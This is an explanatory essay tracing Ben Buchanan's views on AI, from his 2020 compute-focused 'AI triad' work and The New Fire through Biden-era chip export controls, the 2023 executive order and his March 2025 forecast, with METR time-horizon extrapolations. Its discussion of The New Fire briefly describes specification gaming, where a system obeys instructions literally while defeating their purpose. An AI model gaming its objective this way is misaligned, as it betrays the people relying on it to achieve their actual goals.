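# Ben Buchanan's views on AI, from the AI triad to his 2025 forecast

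## The case for computing power and The New Fire, 2020 to 2022

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). He served in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2025, finally as special adviser for AI, and now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. In March 2025, weeks after leaving government, he said on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, that extraordinarily capable AI systems were likely within a couple of years. He had argued publicly about AI since 2020, when he said that governments were neglecting computing power, or compute, the processing that trains and runs AI systems. The Biden administration later restricted sales of advanced chips to China, a policy he and several like-minded colleagues had pushed for.

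Buchanan came to AI from the study of hacking. He took a doctorate at King's College London, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*, and by 2018 he was a postdoctoral fellow in Harvard's Cybersecurity Project. His first two books, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020), deal with cyber operations between states. Around 2015 he began to think that AI raised bigger questions than the "cat-and-mouse game" of hackers and defenders, as he told podcast host Jordan Schneider a decade later in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET opened in January 2019 and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, according to its report *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (Hwang, 2020). Buchanan directed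 CSET's CyberAI Project. The center reports that he asked on one podcast whether machine learning gave attackers anything they did not already have.

### The AI triad

In August 2020 CSET published Buchanan's report *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. He wrote it for policymakers and summarized the subject in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power, algorithms and data make up the triad. Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the field this way. His contribution was to connect the three parts to national security policy.

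A machine learning model is, roughly, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The algorithm determines how those numbers turn an input into a prediction, and how they should change when the prediction is wrong. The data provide the examples on which the model makes its predictions. Training takes a lot of compute, the processing power for the arithmetic, because every example sets off calculations across the whole network. Buchanan illustrated this with GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They built an algorithm with some 175 billion parameters that learned to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. Some of the resulting text struck 88 percent of readers as convincingly human.

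Each input calls for different policies. Better algorithms come from a small number of skilled researchers, so a government that puts algorithms first will look to its universities and visa rules. One that puts data first will try to widen researchers' access to useful datasets, and will have to deal with the prejudices that old records carry into new systems. One that puts compute first will focus on who can buy chips, who can make them, and whether its own academics can afford them. A 2026 blog post about the report, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, sensibly argues that data are a poorer strategic asset than the comparison with oil suggests, because they, unlike barrels of oil, are not interchangeable. A billion consumer records, for example, are no help in building a military targeting system.

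Buchanan stressed that the three inputs work in combination. He also cited a well-known argument for putting compute first, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin", because the price of computation kept falling and researchers kept planning as though it would not. Buchanan was cautious about chip export controls. He thought they might help the United States for some years but could also spur China to build its own chip industry.

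### Compute as leverage over China

*The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Buchanan published in *Foreign Affairs* that same month and Majalla later reprinted, is much less reserved. He began from the same triad but said that policymakers focused heavily on data and algorithms while treating compute as "a boring commodity". He judged that China did well at data and algorithms but lagged in compute. An American official would therefore conclude that China had a built-in advantage if they measured the contest by data, and the reverse if they measured it by compute.

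Buchanan cited OpenAI's estimate that the compute used by the top AI projects rose by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. If phone batteries had improved at the same rate, one that lasted a day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, explains only a small part of the rise in compute. Engineers had also learned to train one system on many chips at once, and chipmakers had begun to tailor their products to machine learning.

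His other evidence was about who makes the chips. A new chip factory cost more than $20 billion, and few countries could build a competitive one. American firms dominated chip design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China had been trying to catch up since 1977 and had started a large state investment fund in 2014, yet it still imported 84 percent of its chips. Foreign companies made half of the chips produced in China.

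Much of this rested on work by Buchanan's colleagues. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Saif Khan had already argued for controls on chipmaking machines, especially photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Khan and Flynn (2020) showed how few companies and countries supplied these machines in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Manufacturing equipment accounts for as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a chip factory, and three countries (the United States, the Netherlands and Japan) held over 90 percent of the market for it. Only ASML and Nikon sold the essential photolithography machines at scale, and only ASML made the most advanced type. The more general idea that the geography of chips would shape the geopolitics of machine learning had appeared earlier, in a section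 of *Computational Power and the Social* (2018).

The suppliers matter because of the objection Buchanan had raised in his own report. If the United States stops selling China finished chips but does nothing else, Chinese buyers have to turn to Chinese manufacturers, who gain a protected market and can still buy foreign machines to serve it. Carrick Flynn, another CSET researcher, had warned of this outcome in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). If the allies also withhold the machines, the Chinese manufacturers have far less to expand with.

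Buchanan made the same argument in *Foreign Affairs*. He conceded that controls on chips or equipment "might well have diminishing marginal returns", since the absence of Western competitors could help Chinese industry in the long run. He considered limiting access to equipment perhaps the most promising option, because China was less likely to develop that equipment on its own. The Trump administration had set a precedent in 2018, when it persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of a single $150 million machine. Buchanan thought the time to act was probably running out. He also wanted more investment in the chip industries of the United States and its allies, and affordable compute for academics, few if any of whom could have paid for a system like GPT-3.

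The report and the article are compatible and differ mostly in emphasis. The report describes compute as one of three inputs, while the article describes it as the overlooked source of American advantage. The controls are a gamble in the report, and in the article that gamble looks worth taking if they cover the right machines.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Buchanan relied on scaling laws for the further claim that more compute will go on producing better AI, which the evidence above does not show. Scaling laws are measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers then at OpenAI, made them famous. The team trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word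 or part of one), and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

They measured error as "loss". A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the average penalty for having given a low probability to the token that did come next. When the researchers divided a compute budget in the best way between a bigger model and more training, the loss followed a simple formula:

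L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.

Because the exponent is 0.050, multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89. That cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent, so halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute.

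Buchanan's article gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 of these units, for which the formula predicts a loss of about 1.76. For a model with a thousandth of the compute, it predicts about 2.49. The smaller model would typically give the correct next token a probability of around 8 percent and the larger one around 17 percent, so a 29 percent fall in loss roughly doubles the typical probability of the correct token. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the formula's constants are specific to the text and vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used.

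The formula also bears on Buchanan's complaint about data. Kaplan and colleagues found that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Ten times the compute called for a model more than five times as large but less than twice the data. Anyone who believed those figures in 2020 had a technical reason to worry less about China's data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have since fitted other scaling laws with different results. The inference about China's data was therefore weaker than it must have looked in 2020.

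Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the "real turning point" came somewhere between 2018 and 2020, when the scaling laws took shape and he became convinced that compute was "the fulcrum". He said the scaling laws paper "put real math behind the intuition" that a few people already had, and he credited it to Dario Amodei and the team that later founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei was one of its ten authors and gave guidance, but Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Buchanan took GPT-3, released in May 2020, as further evidence that large investments in compute would produce more capable machines. He said this was enough to convince him and others who later joined the Biden administration.

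The scaling study and GPT-3 together could persuade someone whom neither might have persuaded alone. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, so OpenAI was betting a lot of money that the curve would hold well outside the range where anyone had measured it. The curve also describes only loss, which means little to a national security official. But GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, correct grammar, unscramble anagrams, translate, and write a story from a headline and a one-sentence summary, as Buchanan noted in *Foreign Affairs*.

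Still, this is a recollection, offered after five years in which, as he put it, the scaling laws had held. His writing from 2020 supports part of it, since GPT-3 is the main example in both the article and the introduction to the triad report. But the article doesn't mention Kaplan and colleagues, and its figures for the growth of compute show how much developers used, not how much each increase improved results. The weight Buchanan now gives the scaling paper may well be accurate, but it rests on his memory. He also remembers the article as bolder than it was. In 2025 he summed it up as advice to stop focusing on data and start focusing on computing power, but in 2020 he had written that data and algorithms "are critical", though of little use without compute behind them.

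The case for computing power was also open to doubt at the time. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest scales they tested, but they noted that it must eventually flatten because loss cannot fall to zero. A scaling law is a fit to data over a limited range, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as "a local empirical model rather than as a universal theorem". Another publication from CSET, Buchanan's own think tank, calls the growth in training compute between 2012 and 2018 unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty, and concludes that the next decade of AI could not depend on more compute alone.

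The small exponent also complicates the argument about China. Buchanan's case for using chips as leverage is that if each step forward takes ten times as much compute as the last, a country without access to the best chips will struggle to keep up. But by the same formula, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute ends up with a loss only about 12 percent higher. Whether that gap is decisive or trivial depends on what a model can do at each level of loss, which the formula does not predict.

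### The New Fire

Buchanan's fullest statement from these years is *The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI*, a book he wrote with Andrew Imbrie, a colleague at CSET. MIT Press published it in March 2022, but the two finished it before either entered government, according to the author note at the bookseller Abbey's. It therefore shows what Buchanan thought before he had any part in policy and before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

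Buchanan and Imbrie chose the title *The New Fire* because they found the common comparison of AI to electricity too reassuring, as the IET's *Book review* explains. After a couple of centuries of work, electricity runs safely and cheaply in the background of modern life, which can't be said of AI. They preferred to compare AI to fire, which is both useful and destructive and whose effects depend on who tends it.

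The New Fire sorts the people who argue about AI into three camps. As James Voorhees, a cyber analyst, describes them in his review for The Cipher Brief, evangelists see no downside to AI so long as people manage it well, warriors may see both its benefits and its dangers but want it used for national security, and Cassandras expect disaster. Many evangelists are hostile to military work, and Google met that hostility when it took on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. The dispute over lethal autonomous weapons is mainly between Cassandras, who think the risks are unmanageable, and warriors, who think they are manageable. Warriors also argue that China has fewer moral constraints and would gain an advantage if it built such weapons and the United States did not.

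The early chapters of *The New Fire* return to the triad and describe how AI can go wrong. Amazon trained a hiring program on its own records, and the program overwhelmingly recommended men. Often nobody can tell why a system produced a particular result. A system may also follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose, a failure known as specification gaming. Voorhees gives the example of Mickey Mouse and the broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Buchanan was therefore writing about machines that pursue the wrong goal well before he held office, in a book mainly about geopolitics.

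The central question of *The New Fire* is whether AI favours autocracies. There is a serious case that it does. The Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state, while American firms can refuse to work with the Pentagon, and some have. An autocrat can use AI to watch the population and silence dissent. John Ringquist, a US Army officer, observed in a 2024 review of the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that Buchanan and Imbrie also assume autocracies will have fewer qualms about letting machines kill.

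The two authors respond with a claim that they repeat through the book: "Technology is not deterministic; it shapes and is shaped by human choices and society." They think democracies can come out ahead, provided they develop AI deliberately and for good ends. The argument about compute gives this hope some support, because if chips decide the contest, the advantage lies with the United States and its partners, most of them democracies, for as long as they control the supply. A contest decided by data would instead give an early advantage to a state that collects everything about its citizens.

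Reviewers mostly liked the book. Voorhees found its answers even-handed and called it "a necessary corrective" to alarmist writing about AI, democracy and China. His criticisms are more telling than his praise because he broadly agrees with the authors. He thought they had underrated the obstacles facing China's leader, Xi Jinping, which could easily stop the country from becoming the innovator Xi commands it to be. He said some of their proposals on education and immigration had been tried before and others had no political prospects. He also wanted more on cyber defence, where he saw more real work under way than the book describes. Ringquist thought the chapters on hacking and deception, a subject in which Buchanan had made his career, were perhaps the most useful. The bookseller The Nile quotes Andrew Robinson, writing in *Nature*, as calling the book an "authoritative, coruscating analysis",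 though booksellers tend to select favourable quotations.

The *Foreign Affairs* article and the introduction to the triad report give no date for human-level AI, and neither Voorhees nor Ringquist mentions one in *The New Fire*.

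## AI policy in the Biden White House, 2021 to January 2025

Buchanan left Georgetown for the White House in 2021 and stayed for all four years of Joe Biden's presidency. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he was director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign and defence policy staff, and later White House special adviser for AI. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates the second post from June 2023 to January 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* lists him as special adviser from 2021, but that date probably marks the start of his White House service, since the Security Council post came first. As special adviser he worked from the office of the White House chief of staff and had more say over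 domestic policy.

### The October 2022 export controls

Several of the people who arrived with Buchanan in 2021 shared his conviction about compute. He named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and Saif Khan, a CSET colleague who had argued for controls on chipmaking machines in 2019, to ChinaTalk. Their superiors were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and then Ukraine, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave the group "a lot of rope". Other agencies still had to agree. In one meeting an official told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory, but government was practice. Buchanan found the process slow, though he accepted that nobody should lightly cut off a country of China's size from an important technology.

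In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including computing. On 7 October, several weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The bureau would normally refuse these licences. The rule also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

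The official reasons for the chip export controls were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its citizens. It lists AI as one of several uses for the chips. Buchanan has relied on this rationale ever since. He told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can.

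Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pressed Buchanan on this in December 2024. Allen pointed out that an agency has to give reasons that the law recognizes, but need not give every reason its officials had in mind. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan would not speak for his colleagues, but said of himself, "my cards are on the table as a professor", referring to his 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article.

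Buchanan did not need AGI to justify the rule, but he wanted the rule in large part because he expected AI to keep getting more capable. Someone who in 2022 expected AI progress to stall could still have wanted to keep these chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories. They would have had less reason to accept large losses for American chipmakers or to keep tightening the rule every year.

The equipment controls went less well than the chip controls, although Buchanan had thought in 2020 that equipment might be the most promising target. Washington could have used its foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to foreign goods made with American technology, to stop Dutch and Japanese firms from selling machines to China. Instead it negotiated with the two governments, which later joined the controls. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking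 equipment had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan agreed that a blanket ban had been the more aggressive option and said his own view "was always maximalist". Sullivan has conceded that China got more machines than it would have if Washington had coerced its allies. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he defended the choice by saying that bullying friends does long-term harm, though he said he could not prove it.

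### The flaw in the 2022 threshold

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it passed two tests at once. One measured how much arithmetic the chip could do:

score = bit length of each operation × trillions of operations per second

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip met the test with a score of 4,800 or more, which it could reach with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The other test measured how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips, and the threshold was 600 gigabytes per second.

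The second test made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a slow link can hold up the whole system. But the rule restricted only chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing only the link. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and has a link of 600 gigabytes per second. The A800, which Nvidia made for China, had the same score but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later did the same with the newer H100, whose version for China was the H800. Chinese developers could therefore keep buying chips that calculated about as fast as the banned ones, and only had to work around the slower link.

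The Commerce Department fixed this in October 2023. According to the National Law Review, it dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. This change restricted the A800. The department also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that a chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. One official said this was to prevent buyers from combining small chips to match a large one. For example, a chip with a score of 1,600 and an area of 270 square millimetres just reaches the density limit, and three of them would have a combined score of 4,800, the main threshold.

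The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other destinations, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on. Officials would normally approve applications for many of these destinations, unless the buyer's parent company was based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

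Sullivan now says that the link criterion "didn't make sense". Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used the density measure from the start and moved earlier on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The administration did not restrict this memory until December 2024. He regards these as technical details in a policy whose basic idea was right. That is partly fair, but the details decided which chips China could buy, and for about a year they left a large gap in the controls.

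### From the 2023 executive order to the infrastructure order

Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023. Most of it dealt with areas such as hiring, housing and health care. The part that mattered most to the leading AI companies required them to report very large training runs to the government and share the results of their safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan said that the requirement affected only "the top couple labs" and was the closest the administration came to regulating AI. He said some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of an employee's work.

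The threshold applied the 2020 argument about compute to domestic policy. It was based on the assumption that the models most likely to be dangerous would be those that took the most computing power to train, and that they would mostly be larger than anything then on the market. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer capable models each year. Donald Trump repealed the order on returning to office in January 2025, before anyone could see how well the threshold would work over time.

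The administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, inside the government's standards agency, to test advanced models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, but by December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it examine models before release. Buchanan told CSIS that employees at the companies welcomed the help, since few of them knew much about biology. The administration was betting that future models would be dangerous enough to need government experts, and that companies would cooperate without a law. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

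Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, help other developers build on a system, but users can easily remove safeguards such as a refusal to help make a biological weapon. The 2023 order did not settle whether to restrict these models and asked for a study. After taking public comments, officials concluded in July 2024 that there was not yet enough evidence for restrictions and that the government should keep monitoring the models as they improved. Buchanan defended both conclusions. The administration imposed no restrictions before leaving office.

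In May 2024 Buchanan flew to Geneva for talks on AI with Chinese officials. The American side wanted to discuss safety, on the assumption that rivals could still share an interest in preventing accidents. The meeting ended without a joint statement. Buchanan has since correctly cited it as proof that the United States was willing to talk while it restricted chip exports, but he has not claimed that the talks changed anything in Beijing.

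The national security memorandum of October 2024 is most relevant to his later forecast. Buchanan saw AI as a rare case of a revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded. Public money had given officials some understanding of and control over nuclear weapons, space technology and the early internet, but they had neither by default with AI. The memorandum therefore directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt the new general-purpose models, and offered AI companies help in protecting their work from spies. It also listed uses of AI that the government would not allow. One of Buchanan's examples of a good use was analyzing satellite imagery, which the United States collects in far greater quantities than human analysts can review.

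Officials who had used AI for decades tended to think they were already handling it well. Buchanan answered that older military AI usually learned one task from labelled examples, whereas the new models could do many tasks. He and his colleagues called this "a paradigm shift within AI". Buchanan and his colleagues had three months to carry out the memorandum. Trump had not repealed it by March 2025, but late that year Buchanan said he no longer knew its status. He also worried that the agencies were losing the people who understood the technology best.

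The last of these measures was an order on electricity. In September 2024 the White House had brought together the heads of AI companies, data centre builders and utilities to find out what was holding them back. Buchanan told CSIS that he was worried about power, not money, chips or data, because American electricity demand had barely grown in 25 years and the country was no longer used to building for growth. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to speed up permits for data centres and for the power plants to run them, preferably clean ones. The order made sense only if developers would keep needing much more compute. Trump revoked it in July 2025 but replaced it with his own order to speed up data centre permits, which rested on the same premise.

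### What he said about the pace of AI in office

In the CSIS talk on 9 December 2024, 42 days before the administration ended, Buchanan said that government had to move as fast as the technology "or we're going to be left in the dust". He ranked AI with nuclear weapons and space flight, and said he had long been certain of its importance for national security.

When Allen raised AGI in a question about the memorandum, Buchanan described systems that could do more than one task, "without getting into the AGI discussion", and said they would be of tremendous value "even if they're not general intelligence". He gave no timelines, but less than three months later he told a large audience to expect something like AGI within a couple of years.

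At the end of his time in office, Buchanan publicly argued for urgency based on what AI systems could already do and how quickly they were improving. A serving official has good reasons to avoid giving dates, so the talk is poor evidence that he changed his mind over the winter. He later said that the trend lines had already looked clear to him in the White House, but the talk doesn't confirm that either.

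### Disputes over the controls

Ezra Klein raised several objections when he interviewed Buchanan in March 2025. He first said that denying China the central technology of the next era was "pretty damn antagonistic" and might have made China compete harder. Buchanan answered that refusing to sell someone your most advanced technology is "not a declaration of war". He favored the export controls partly because they slowed China down without requiring the United States to speed up. The United States could then use its lead to work on safety, and perhaps to work with China.

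He also brought up the security dilemma, the subject of his early academic work, in which states misread each other's defensive steps as threats. Klein didn't think China had misread anything, because American officials openly wanted to reach powerful AI first and the controls were meant to help them do it. Buchanan largely conceded the point, saying of the Chinese, "I'm sure they do see it that way."

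His better defence is how China responded. Sullivan says that his team considered retaliation beforehand and kept the controls narrow to avoid it. China did not respond to the 2022 rule by cutting off rare earths, the metals much of American industry depends on. He says the massive reaction came in 2025, after Trump imposed tariffs of 145 percent. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy*, conclude that the technology restrictions made diplomacy harder in 2022 but that relations steadied in the second half of Biden's term. They drew on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had an interest in that story, and neither they nor Sullivan could see how Chinese leaders reasoned. Still, the record suggests that the controls were compatible with a working relationship. They may also have driven China to invest more in its own chips, a risk Buchanan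 himself had warned of in 2020.

Nvidia's complaint about the controls was financial. Buchanan first replied that demand for AI chips exceeded supply, so every advanced chip would sell, and that Nvidia's share price had risen tenfold since October 2022. Klein asked him to address the strong version of the argument, that losing China must shrink Nvidia's market in the long run. "Sure", Buchanan said, and added that national security was worth the cost. He should probably have begun with that answer, because the share price shows that the controls did not ruin Nvidia, but not how much more it would have earned with Chinese customers.

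Weak enforcement is a greater threat to the policy than either of these, because it could make the costs pointless. Allen asked about press reports of large-scale smuggling, and reports that AI chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. Buchanan said that he had no part in individual investigations. But he quoted his colleagues at the Commerce Department, "You don't dam half a river", and agreed that poor enforcement would undermine the whole strategy.

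A year later he told ChinaTalk that he didn't accept the argument that the American government couldn't enforce the rules. He said it "should do this and could do this", although he agreed that the bureau responsible was chronically short of money. He said the administration had hired more than a thousand people to work on AI across many agencies, but he did not say that they had made smuggling harder. His reply amounts to an argument for a bigger enforcement budget, but it doesn't establish how well the controls worked without one.

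### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to offer the strongest evidence against Buchanan's whole approach. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the next month. Both came close to the best American systems at what looked like a small fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares plunged. If skilled engineers could do this with few chips, perhaps compute was not the deciding factor.

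Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that the White House had been following DeepSeek since about November 2023 and that the excitement about it was unwarranted. He thought V3 deserved more attention than R1, because the efficiency gains had come from V3 and a reasoning model built on top of it would not need much more compute. American companies were making similar gains. DeepSeek's chief executive had named the shortage of advanced chips as the company's main obstacle. Buchanan concluded that the United States should "tighten the screws".

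DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower chip-to-chip links to comply with the 2022 rule. The controls had not been effective on these chips, so V3 is not evidence that a Chinese company could match American ones under effective controls. Buchanan said that DeepSeek had bought some of its chips legally and, it seemed, smuggled others. The result is also uncomfortable for him, since the legal chips were on sale because of a rule he had helped bring about, and DeepSeek's engineers had managed very well with the slower links.

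Later evidence supports his main point. DeepSeek is famous for using little compute, but when it published its V3.2 model in December 2025, its engineers acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models. They attributed this to having used less compute in training, and planned to use more.

"Compute matters less" is true in the sense that any given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Buchanan granted this when he described a frontier that will always be expensive, with cheaper systems following some way behind. The phrase can also mean that extra compute no longer gives an advantage, which DeepSeek's own engineers evidently don't believe. If the United States and China both become ten times more efficient, the country with more chips is still ahead, but the other can now build what only its rival could build before. Export controls can therefore preserve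 a lead, but they can only delay China in reaching any particular capability, including a dangerous one.

### Andreessen's account

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who became an adviser to Trump, has accused the Biden White House of planning to hand AI to a few companies. He says that at a meeting in May 2024, very senior staff told him and his business partner that AI would belong to "two or three large companies" under direct government control, and that "there will be no startups". He has said that the conversation pushed him towards Trump.

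Klein asked Buchanan whether this matched his own conversation with Andreessen. Buchanan said they had met once and that Andreessen had talked about startups and competition, but he did not say how he had replied. Instead, he pointed to the 2023 order, which had a long section on competition, and to the government's purchasing rules, under which agencies were to buy AI from a wide range of suppliers. He thought the cost of compute favoured big companies, but said the administration had pushed against that.

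The July 2024 decision on open-weight models is the best evidence on Buchanan's side. Two months after the meeting, the administration had an obvious opportunity to announce an end to the free release of AI models, and it declined to restrict them. Still, Andreessen was describing plans for a second term that never came, and he did not name the officials who spoke to him. One of them may well have said something like what he remembers, though it would have been at odds with what the administration did.

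## The March 2025 forecast on The Ezra Klein Show

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after the Biden administration ended, Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", which ends in January 2029. He said he did not love the term artificial general intelligence, but he thought it would fit these systems.

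Buchanan became more careful when Klein asked what these systems would be capable of. He gave the usual definition of AGI, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, but said he did not know that "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so". He did expect "something like that", a system of remarkable breadth that would sometimes outdo people, whatever the field. Klein suggested that this meant systems that could replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan said yes, "or key parts of cognitively demanding jobs". His addition broadens Klein's description to include, for example, a system that can draft a lawyer's contracts but can't be trusted to advise the client.

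Buchanan thought the label AGI would fit within a couple of years, but doubted that any system would meet the usual definition within four. He was probably using the label loosely in the first claim. The looser forecast is more plausible but harder to prove wrong, because he never said how close a system must come to count as "something like" AGI. At the end of the interview, while recommending a book by George Saunders on Russian short stories, he described some cognitive tasks as "a long way off for machines" and hoped that interpreting literature was one of them.

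The bolder claims in the episode came from Klein and the show, not from Buchanan. Klein opened by saying that people in AI companies and in government kept telling him AGI was two to three years away, meaning AI that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people. Klein thought they were right. The show chose the title, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan spoke only for himself and, at times, for an administration that had already left office.

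### What he based it on

Buchanan's main evidence was "trend lines that looked very clear", which he had seen in the White House when he had no commercial reason to promote AI. He did not say what they measured, so listeners could not check his claim. The trend lines may have been the scaling laws that had impressed him by 2020, test scores, or something the public has never seen.

Buchanan had also heard warnings from the AI companies. He said their executives rarely lobbied him for particular policies and mostly told him to get ready, because AI was coming "much sooner than you think". The companies knew more about their unreleased models than anyone else did, but they also had the most to gain if officials believed them. Klein fairly pointed out that Buchanan, who later advised Anthropic, was not on an AI company's payroll at the time, but this does not make the companies' own warnings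 any more independent.

Both men were impressed by products already on sale. Klein had asked OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports, about the tension between James Madison's constitutional design and today's polarized national parties. Within minutes it produced a report about as good as the median of what his research teams would produce in days. Buchanan said that people who didn't use these systems probably didn't appreciate how good they were, and that today's systems were the worst there would ever be. That last remark is true of nearly every technology, and a forecast of "within a couple of years" also requires an estimate of how fast the systems will improve.

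### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published such a rate two weeks after the interview. It came too late to be Buchanan's source, but it shows how someone can draw a line on a graph and read a date from it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest takes a person a second or so. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock. The researchers then had AI models try the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

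probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's time horizon. It measures difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

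GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. In the first version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. Between those dates the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. If that continued, the horizon m months after March 2025 would be

50 minutes × 2^(m/7)

Over two years, the horizon would double about 3.4 times, growing nearly elevenfold to nine hours. But the models of 2024 had been improving faster, with the horizon doubling about every 143 days. These two rates give very different horizons by the end of Trump's term.

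| Date | Horizon if it doubles every seven months | Horizon if it doubles every 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 9 hours | 29 hours |
| January 2029 | 80 hours | about 750 hours |

In Buchanan's "couple of years," the slower rate would give models an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person one long working day. The length of task they could complete at those odds would rise to about two working weeks by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, and would not reach a working month of 167 hours until around September 2029. At the faster rate, it would pass four working months by January 2029. Progress would have to be closer to the faster rate for models to offer much more than good help with a day's programming within Buchanan's "couple of years."

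METR's later measurements fit the faster rate better. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. She warned against taking the number literally, because few of the tasks are that long and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also enlarged its set of tasks since 2025, so the comparison is rough. Still, even 5.3 hours is above both figures in the table for March 2026. METR has since tested newer models, but in May 2026 it warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

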